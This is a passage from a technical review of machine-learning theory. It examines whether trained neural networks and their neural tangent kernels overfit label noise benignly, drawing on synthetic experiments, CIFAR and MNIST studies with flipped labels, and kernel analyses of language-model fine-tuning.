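Ju and colleagues trained bias-free networks on nonlinear targets, with 50 inputs on the unit circle. The learnable target is the sum of $\sin k\theta+\cos k\theta$ over $k=0,1,2,4$, where $\theta$ is the angle of the input. The unlearnable target is the same sum over $k=3,5,7,9$. They ran gradient descent for 2000 passes over the data with step size $1/\sqrt N$, and each curve averages nine runs.

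For the learnable target, the linearised network's test error falls as the width grows and levels off far below 4, the error of always predicting zero. The trained network's error is usually close to the linearised network's over a wide range of widths. But the squared noise in all 50 labels adds up to only 0.01, a variance of 0.0002 per label, which is too small to visibly raise the test error even if all of it reached the predictions. The comparison shows that the two models learn the target about equally well, but it gives almost no evidence about how noise affects their test error.

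For the unlearnable target, the linearised network at every width does worse than predicting zero, and the trained network follows the same trend. This target is orthogonal to every function that a ReLU network without biases can compute, so the test error is exactly 4 plus the mean square of the fitted function. Fitting the labels more closely usually requires a larger function. Since this holds for any hidden weights, the agreement between the two models follows from the architecture and is not evidence of lazy training.

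Ju and colleagues studied larger noise with the linearised network alone, comparing noise variances of 0, 0.04 and 0.16 at $n=50$. As the width grows, the three error curves flatten at different heights. If the straight-line rule from the fixed-dimension section holds approximately here, the two noisy curves should level off about 0.027 and 0.107 above the noiseless one.

In a regression on $N$ independent Gaussian features, by contrast, the noise contributes $\sigma_\varepsilon^2\,n/(N-n-1)$ to the test error, which vanishes as $N$ grows. With 50 samples and 5000 features, this is about 1% of the noise variance, but the fit also misses 99% of the target. The tangent features avoid that loss because their kernel converges to a fixed limit that can learn the target, but the fixed limit also means that extra width cannot remove the noise.

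The earlier finding that more samples do not shrink the gap comes from another run with 20,000 neurons and a noise variance of 0.01. All these widths are hard to connect with the paper's theorem, which requires nearly 100 million neurons even for 50 samples on a circle.

### Fifteen noisy points and an oscillating activation

In low dimension, the theorems predict that a plain ReLU network overfits harmfully and that adding a suitable sine wave to the activation prevents this. Haas and colleagues tested the prediction on trained networks. They drew 15 inputs from the unit circle and set each label to the first coordinate plus noise of variance 0.25. They then trained two networks on one sample at a time for 2500 passes, with a learning rate of 0.04. One network used the ReLU, and the other used the ReLU plus the small, fast sine wave described earlier. Both had 20,000 hidden neurons and paired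 initialisation. Full-batch gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.4 gave similar results.

The plain ReLU network's test error rises as it fits the noise. With the sine term, the training error quickly falls to zero while the test error keeps falling and ends close to the lowest possible value. Haas and colleagues repeated the experiment 100 times with new data and new initial weights. The plain ReLU networks' predictions are nearly right on average but vary widely between repetitions. The predictions of the networks with the sine term vary much less and shrink slightly towards zero, as expected from a ridge penalty. A plain ReLU network would predict about as well if training stopped at exactly the right moment.

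The activation is the sum of a ReLU term and a sine term, so the trained network also splits into two parts. The ReLU part alone gives a smooth curve close to the target, while the sine part fits the noise at the training inputs and returns towards zero between them. This matches the split into a smooth fit and spikes in the kernel theory. The sine part returns to zero less reliably in the network than in the exact kernel solution, perhaps because 20,000 waves with random frequencies and phases do not cancel completely.

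At 15 samples, a rough calculation with the infinite-width kernels gives an excess risk of about 0.09 with the sine term and 0.17 without it, so the gain is large but the excess risk is not yet negligible. Haas and colleagues chose the wave's amplitude and frequency for this data set, and report that other choices did worse. Benign overfitting requires the frequency to increase with $n$, but they did not test this by training networks at a series of sample sizes.

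The larger simulations solve the kernel problem directly, with 1000 inputs on the ordinary sphere and a noise variance of 0.5. The target is $x_1+x_2^2+\sin x_3+x_1x_2x_3$. Narrower spikes lower the excess risk until it levels off. The weight on the narrow kernel then matters a great deal, and its best value equals the best penalty for ordinary ridge regression. If the spikes are too wide, a sum of two Gaussian kernels predicts extremely badly, while a sum of two Laplace kernels is less sensitive. With narrow spikes and a well-chosen weight, the Gaussian version does better. A more complicated target needed a smaller weight, so the right setting depends on the data as well as the noise.

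### Localised neurons on the sphere

Park and colleagues measured the excess risk at five sample sizes for the kernel of their localised ReLU initialisation. The inputs lie on the unit sphere in three dimensions, the target is $x_3/2$, and the noise is $\pm 1/4$ with equal probability. They set the ridge to $r=n^{1/4}$ and shrank the caps according to their theory, from a radius of 0.00025 at $n=250$ to 0.000013 at $n=4000$. They used five samples at each size and kept only samples whose inputs were far enough apart for the caps not to interfere.

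Late in training, when the fit is essentially exact, the mean excess risk falls from $0.143\,\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ at $n=250$ to $0.0055\,\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ at $n=4000$, a 26-fold drop for 16 times as much data. This is the clearest downward trend in any of these fixed-dimension runs.

Most of the drop in excess risk comes from learning the target better. The two sources of error can be separated by estimating the eigenvalues of the global kernel. At $n=250$, the ridge shrinks the linear target by about 30%, which accounts for roughly nine tenths of the excess risk. Fitted noise adds little error even at this smallest sample size, contributing about $0.014\,\sigma_\varepsilon^2$, and its contribution falls to about $0.003\,\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ at $n=4000$. The theorem's general bound is much looser and allows noise to contribute up to $3\sigma_\varepsilon^2/r$, or $0.38\,\sigma_\varepsilon^2$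 at $n=4000$.

The simulation evaluates the infinite-width kernel flow and does not train a network. It uses the exact split into a global part and spikes, and replaces integrals over the tiny caps with flat-disc approximations. The earlier count of local neurons implies that a network would need at least 66 million hidden neurons at $n=250$ and 25 billion at $n=4000$. The simulation therefore supports only the kernel part of the argument, and the finite-width part relies on the proof.

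### Noise and nonlinear targets in trained networks

None of these simulations tests whether a network can learn a nonlinear target while fitting substantial label noise. Montanari and Zhong trained on noisy labels with linear targets, as did Haas and colleagues, and Ju and colleagues trained on nonlinear targets with almost no noise.

The trained networks also cover few combinations of size and noise. Montanari and Zhong varied the sample size and the noise level together but kept $d=500$ and the width fixed. Ju and colleagues varied the width at one sample size and one noise level, in two dimensions. Varying width, dimension and noise together could show whether the error due to finite width grows with the noise level.

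A useful experiment could run on an ordinary computer. With a quadratic target and $d=100$, the kernel has to learn 5049 independent quadratic polynomials. At 50,000 samples, fitting the noise should add only about a tenth of the noise variance to the excess risk of an interpolating ReLU kernel. Training networks of several widths on the same data and comparing their test errors with the kernel's would show how wide a network must be to match the kernel on a nonlinear target.

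## Experiments on image data

Image classifiers that fit wrong training labels exactly make extra errors on new images, and more data has not removed these errors in experiments so far. Most of these experiments use networks with more than two layers, so they give only indirect evidence about the two-layer networks in the theorems. Many of the networks are also too narrow, and their training steps too large, for the kernel regime.

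Whether the tangent kernel explains how such networks behave is a separate question. A kernel may match a network's accuracy at one sample size but improve more slowly as the sample grows. Even if the two match in accuracy and rate of improvement when trained on correct labels, wrong labels may reduce their accuracy by different amounts.

### How to read a noise profile

Nobody knows the lowest possible error on real photographs, but experimenters can add a known amount of noise by flipping some training labels and leaving the test labels correct. Mallinar and colleagues plot test error against the share of flipped labels, with one curve for each sample size. If two classes are easy to tell apart, the best predictor makes almost no errors on correct test labels as long as fewer than half of the training labels are flipped.

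As $n$ grows, the curves of a benign method therefore fall towards zero at every share below one half. The curves of a tempered method settle above zero, and the curves of a catastrophic method rise to one half even when the share is small.

Test error on correct labels differs from excess risk. If a share $q$ of the test labels were also wrong, an error of $e$ on correct labels would become $q+e(1-2q)$. With $q=e=0.2$ this is 32%, while the best possible error is 20%, so the excess risk is 12 percentage points.

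### Networks trained on flipped labels

In their main experiment, Mallinar and colleagues trained a Wide ResNet, a 28-layer convolutional network, to separate animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10. (A convolutional network applies the same small filters at every position in an image.) They left out frogs and horses to balance the classes, which left 40,000 training images. They used no weight decay or dropout, so that the network would fit even very noisy labels, and they averaged three runs.

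Test error rises with the share of flipped labels. As the sample grows, the error levels off above zero, as in tempered overfitting. The same happens with all ten classes of CIFAR-10, and in a single run with VGG-19, another deep convolutional network, on the larger image collection CINIC-10.

The limiting curves are close to straight lines with slope one. A network that fits training data with 20% wrong labels therefore misclassifies about 20% of new images. The nearest-neighbour rule would do the same if neighbouring images always belonged to the same class, because it would copy a wrong label one time in five. Mallinar and colleagues note that theory has not yet explained why deep networks follow this line.

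Their experiment on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, uses a simpler network that is closer to the one in the theorems. The network is fully connected, with three layers of 1024 neurons, and separates even digits from odd ones. After one pass over the data, the test error approaches zero as $n$ grows, even with flipped labels. When the same network trains until it fits every label, the test error settles above zero, so the longer training causes the higher error.

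Wide ResNets trained to separate zeros from ones in SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, behave in the same way. Mallinar and colleagues chose the stopping time by cross-validation, which tests each candidate on held-out training data. With early stopping, the error is low even at sizeable noise levels and falls towards zero as $n$ grows. These networks can evidently learn the target from noisy labels, as the theorems on early stopping suggest, but they lose accuracy when training continues until they fit the noise.

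Two experiments on artificial data confirm that a difficult target does not cause these errors. In one, the correct label is the same everywhere on a sphere in ten dimensions, and networks that fit the flipped labels still make errors with up to 360,000 samples. Kornowski and colleagues left this task open in every fixed dimension above one, and the experiment suggests that overfitting is tempered there too.

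The other experiment is a regression in five dimensions, where the target is always 1 and the noise has variance 1. The test error comes close to its minimum early in training. It starts to rise when the training error falls below the noise variance, since from then on the network must be fitting noise. At the end of training, the test error exceeds this minimum by an amount that hardly depends on $n$.

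Adding images increases the sample size $n$ but not the dimension $d$, so these experiments do not contradict the results on benign overfitting in growing dimension. The sample sizes are also only moderately large, and Mallinar and colleagues leave open whether interpolating networks overfit benignly on other tasks.

### Accuracy on correct labels

In the most systematic early comparison of networks and kernels, *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks* (2020), the results depended on the architecture. Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with squared loss and small steps, and computed the infinite-width tangent kernel for each architecture. The fully connected networks had three layers of 2048 neurons, and the convolutional ones had eight layers of 512 channels. Some convolutional networks also used pooling, which averages the final features over all positions in the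 image. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

| | One network | One network, starting output subtracted | Average of 64 networks | Tangent kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 48 | 53 | 58 | 58 |
| Convolutional, no pooling | 57 | 61 | 67 | 67 |
| Convolutional, with pooling | 80 | 81 | 84 | 77 |

For the fully connected network, the kernel is ten points more accurate than a single network but matches the average of many. A single network is therefore less accurate mainly because of its random initial weights. Subtracting its initial output closes about half of the gap, which agrees with the earlier calculation that part of the random initial function remains after training.

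With pooling, a single network is more accurate than the kernel, and averaging increases the difference to seven points. Whitening the images, which reduces the correlations between pixels, narrowed the difference for a single network to 1.7 points, with 84.9% accuracy for the network and 83.2% for the kernel.

Ordinary training methods can also make a network behave differently from its tangent kernel. Lee and colleagues scaled the weights of the convolutional network without pooling as in kernel theory, and trained it with weight decay and early stopping. It reached 76% accuracy, while its tangent kernel reached 67%. Large learning rates also made the networks behave less like their kernels.

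Lee and colleagues tuned a ridge penalty for each kernel, so most kernels did not fit the labels exactly. They also added no label noise. Their experiments therefore show how well the kernel predicts accuracy, but do not test benign overfitting.

Similar accuracy is also weak evidence that the tangent kernel describes training. A kernel that corresponds to training only the output layer was as accurate as the tangent kernel or slightly better, at 59%, 67% and 78% for the three architectures. In *Issues with Neural Tangent Kernel Approach to Neural Networks*, Liu, Tai and colleagues (2025) later also found that a kernel that ignores training predicts almost as well as the tangent kernel. They found too that adding a layer changed the network's error and its tangent kernel's error by different amounts.

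### How accuracy improves with data

Networks can gain more from additional data than their kernels. In *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022) trained a convolutional network to separate dogs from horses in a very large set of artificial images resembling CIFAR-10. They used squared loss and the scaling under which very wide networks provably behave like their kernels. In each case the test error fell roughly like $n^{-\beta}$, where $n$ is the number of training images and a larger $\beta$ means faster improvement.

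| | $\beta$ | Increase in data that halves the error |
|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 0.307 | 10-fold |
| Tangent kernel at infinite width | 0.213 | 26-fold |
| Tangent kernel of the finite network at initialisation | 0.185 | 42-fold |

The last column follows from $\beta$, because halving the error takes $2^{1/\beta}$ times as much data. A kernel may be only a few percentage points less accurate than the network at one sample size, but the ratio of their errors grows with sample size as long as these trends continue.

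In the main comparison, Vyas and colleagues stopped training each method when it performed best. When they trained until convergence instead, the exponents were 0.292 for the network and 0.219 for the infinite-width kernel, so early stopping does not explain the difference. The network also still did better when they used steps ten times smaller, or widths from 16 to 1024 channels.

At a fixed sample size, the network's error first fell as its width grew, then rose towards the error of the infinite-width kernel. The effect was clearest when classifying house numbers as odd or even, with 1000 training images and up to 4096 channels. This is expected under lazy training if a narrower network's changing features help it learn the target. Vyas and colleagues point out that the kernel theory applies when the width is far larger than the sample size, while in nearly all practical networks the width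 is far smaller.

### Kernels taken after training

The tangent kernel of an ordinary image network changes a great deal during training. Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) measured this in *Deep learning versus kernel learning* with ResNet20, a 20-layer convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. They trained the full network for some time, replaced it with its linearisation at the current weights, and then trained only the linear model.

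Switching to the linearised network after three or four passes over the data gave at most a third of the error of linearising at the start. Switching after 30 to 90 passes gave about the same error as training the full network for all 200. In the first few passes, the full network did better than its linearisation even with very small steps, so large steps alone do not explain the difference.

Part of the late agreement is automatic, because the linear model starts from the predictions the network has already learned. To avoid this, Vyas and colleagues trained a network on $n$ images, kept only its final tangent kernel, and fitted that kernel from scratch to either the same $n$ images or $n$ new ones. In both cases, the result was about as accurate as the network, so most of what the network had learned was present in its final kernel.

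A kernel learned from a fixed number of images improved more slowly than the network as the sample grew. The exponent was 0.103 for the kernel from a network trained on 16,000 images and 0.097 for the kernel from one trained on 64,000. Both are lower than the initial kernel's exponent, although the learned kernels start out more accurate. To match the network at every sample size, the kernel must also be learned from the additional data.

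The two groups disagree about when the kernel changes. Fort and colleagues describe rapid change for two or three passes, then slow, steady change. Vyas and colleagues plotted error and time on logarithmic scales and found no such slowdown. Their network followed its initial kernel for about half a pass, and then the kernel improved at a steady rate. They consider the two sets of measurements compatible and attribute the apparent transition to the choice of scale.

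More recent work has looked at what the kernel learns. Jiang, Cohen and Li (2025), in *Understanding the Evolution of the Neural Tangent Kernel*, trained a four-layer network and a small vision transformer on about 2000 CIFAR-10 images from two classes. They measured the alignment between the kernel matrix $K$ and the vector of training labels $y$,

$$\frac{y^\top K y}{\|y\|^2\,\|K\|_F},$$

where $\|K\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of $K$. The alignment reaches its maximum of 1 when $K$ is a multiple of $yy^\top$, so that the kernel groups the training images exactly by label.

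Training increased the alignment, and larger steps increased it more. The alignment rose fastest while the loss surface was becoming less sharp, which happens repeatedly when the step size is near its stability limit. This resembles the earlier one-input example, where large steps changed the kernel until training became stable.

The labels in this experiment were correct. With flipped labels, the same process would align the kernel partly with the noise, which could then affect predictions through the features as well as the final fit.

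The choice of loss also matters. *Divergence of Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel in Classification Problems* (2025) reports an example with only six training points in which the kernel of a fully connected network 2000 neurons wide moves increasingly far from its starting value under cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. The kernel is stable at initialisation at that width, so the change comes from training.

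*Learning the Geometry of Materials Space with Trained Neural Tangent Kernels* (2026) also reports that the trained kernel captures most of what a network has learned, but on materials data instead of images. Regression with the trained kernel has errors about 6% larger than the network's, while regression with the kernel at random initialisation does much worse. The regression includes a ridge penalty, so the comparison does not test exact fitting of noisy labels either.

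### Fine-tuning large models

Fine-tuning continues training a network that has already learned from a large general data set. The weights may then need to change only a little, so a fixed kernel could be accurate again. This kernel is computed at the pretrained weights, so it already contains learned features.

*More Than a Toy* (2022) studies such kernels for image networks. According to *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2022), regression with a pretrained kernel came within 6 percentage points of the accuracy of fine-tuning on several image tasks. *More Than a Toy* attributes the advantage of pretrained kernels over randomly initialised ones to better alignment with the target rather than to eigenvalue decay, which is less favourable for the pretrained kernels.

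Malladi and colleagues tested whether the kernel describes fine-tuning on 14 language tasks. It often did when a prompt turned the task into filling in a missing word, such as "great" or "terrible" after a film review. They argue that a pretrained model can almost do this already, so its weights barely have to move. They prove a version of this for very wide networks, assuming that the pretrained model's error on every training example vanishes as the width grows. Randomly flipped labels would violate that assumption, because a model that predicts the right word has a large error on a wrong label.

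Later work extends the theory and tests it on larger models. *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (2026) proves that the tangent kernel stays stable when training starts from pretrained weights in sufficiently wide networks, including the transformer decoders used in language models. *Where You Backpropagate Matters* (2026) checks for lazy training in LLaMA-3-8B, an eight-billion-parameter language model.

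However, small weight changes do not guarantee a close match. In *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a language model with 125 million parameters, with a penalty that pulls the weights towards their pretrained values. The table gives their results for classifying the sentiment of sentences.

| Strength of the pull | Distance the weights moved | Gap between the model's outputs and its linearisation's | Accuracy |
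|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.52 | 2.79 | 91.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 3.33 | 93.0% |
| 10 | 0.34 | 2.30 | 91.2% |
| 50 | 0.29 | 1.71 | 89.3% |

The strongest pull reduces the movement of the weights by almost 90% but the gap by only about 40%, and a moderate pull makes the gap larger than it is with no pull. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues conclude that the pull brings fine-tuning closer to its linearisation with little loss of accuracy, but in these figures the benefit is modest and uneven.

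Pulling the weights toward their initial values makes the kernel approximation more accurate. In the linear model, this pull is a ridge penalty, so it also prevents the model from interpolating the data and fitting all the noise.

### Does the kernel predict the harm from noise?

None of these comparisons between networks and their tangent kernels includes added label noise, so they do not directly show whether the kernel predicts how much harm such noise does. The closest evidence comes from related kernels. Mallinar and colleagues fitted Laplace and Gaussian kernels exactly to MNIST images with flipped labels, and the noise did less harm with the Laplace kernel than with the Gaussian. On a sphere, the Laplace kernel's eigenvalues decay at the same rate as those of the ReLU tangent kernel, so this result agrees with the power-law formula.

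However, a kernel's limiting behaviour can be hard to see at realistic sample sizes. The formula predicts catastrophic overfitting for the Gaussian kernel, but the kernel's overfitting on MNIST looks tempered. Mallinar and colleagues also saw no catastrophic overfitting on a sphere in 1000 dimensions with up to a million samples.

A rough calculation suggests that the tangent kernel would underestimate how much label noise harms image networks. If the classes are $+1$ and $-1$ and 20% of the labels are wrong, the average label is 0.6 in the correct direction and the noise variance is 0.64. If the images fill ten dimensions, the formula leaves a tenth of this variance in the predictions, which is a standard deviation of about 0.25. A prediction has the wrong sign only if noise shifts it by more than 0.6. If the shifts are normally distributed, this happens for about 1% of new images, whereas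 the trained networks misclassify about 20%.

Under the same assumptions, the kernel would misclassify about 14% of images if the images filled only two dimensions. It would match the networks' error rate only if the images filled between one and two dimensions, which is implausibly few for photographs. The calculation relies on an approximate formula in the limit of large samples, so it cannot establish the size of the discrepancy. If the discrepancy is real, one possible cause is that a trained network's kernel adapts to the wrong labels as well as the correct ones.
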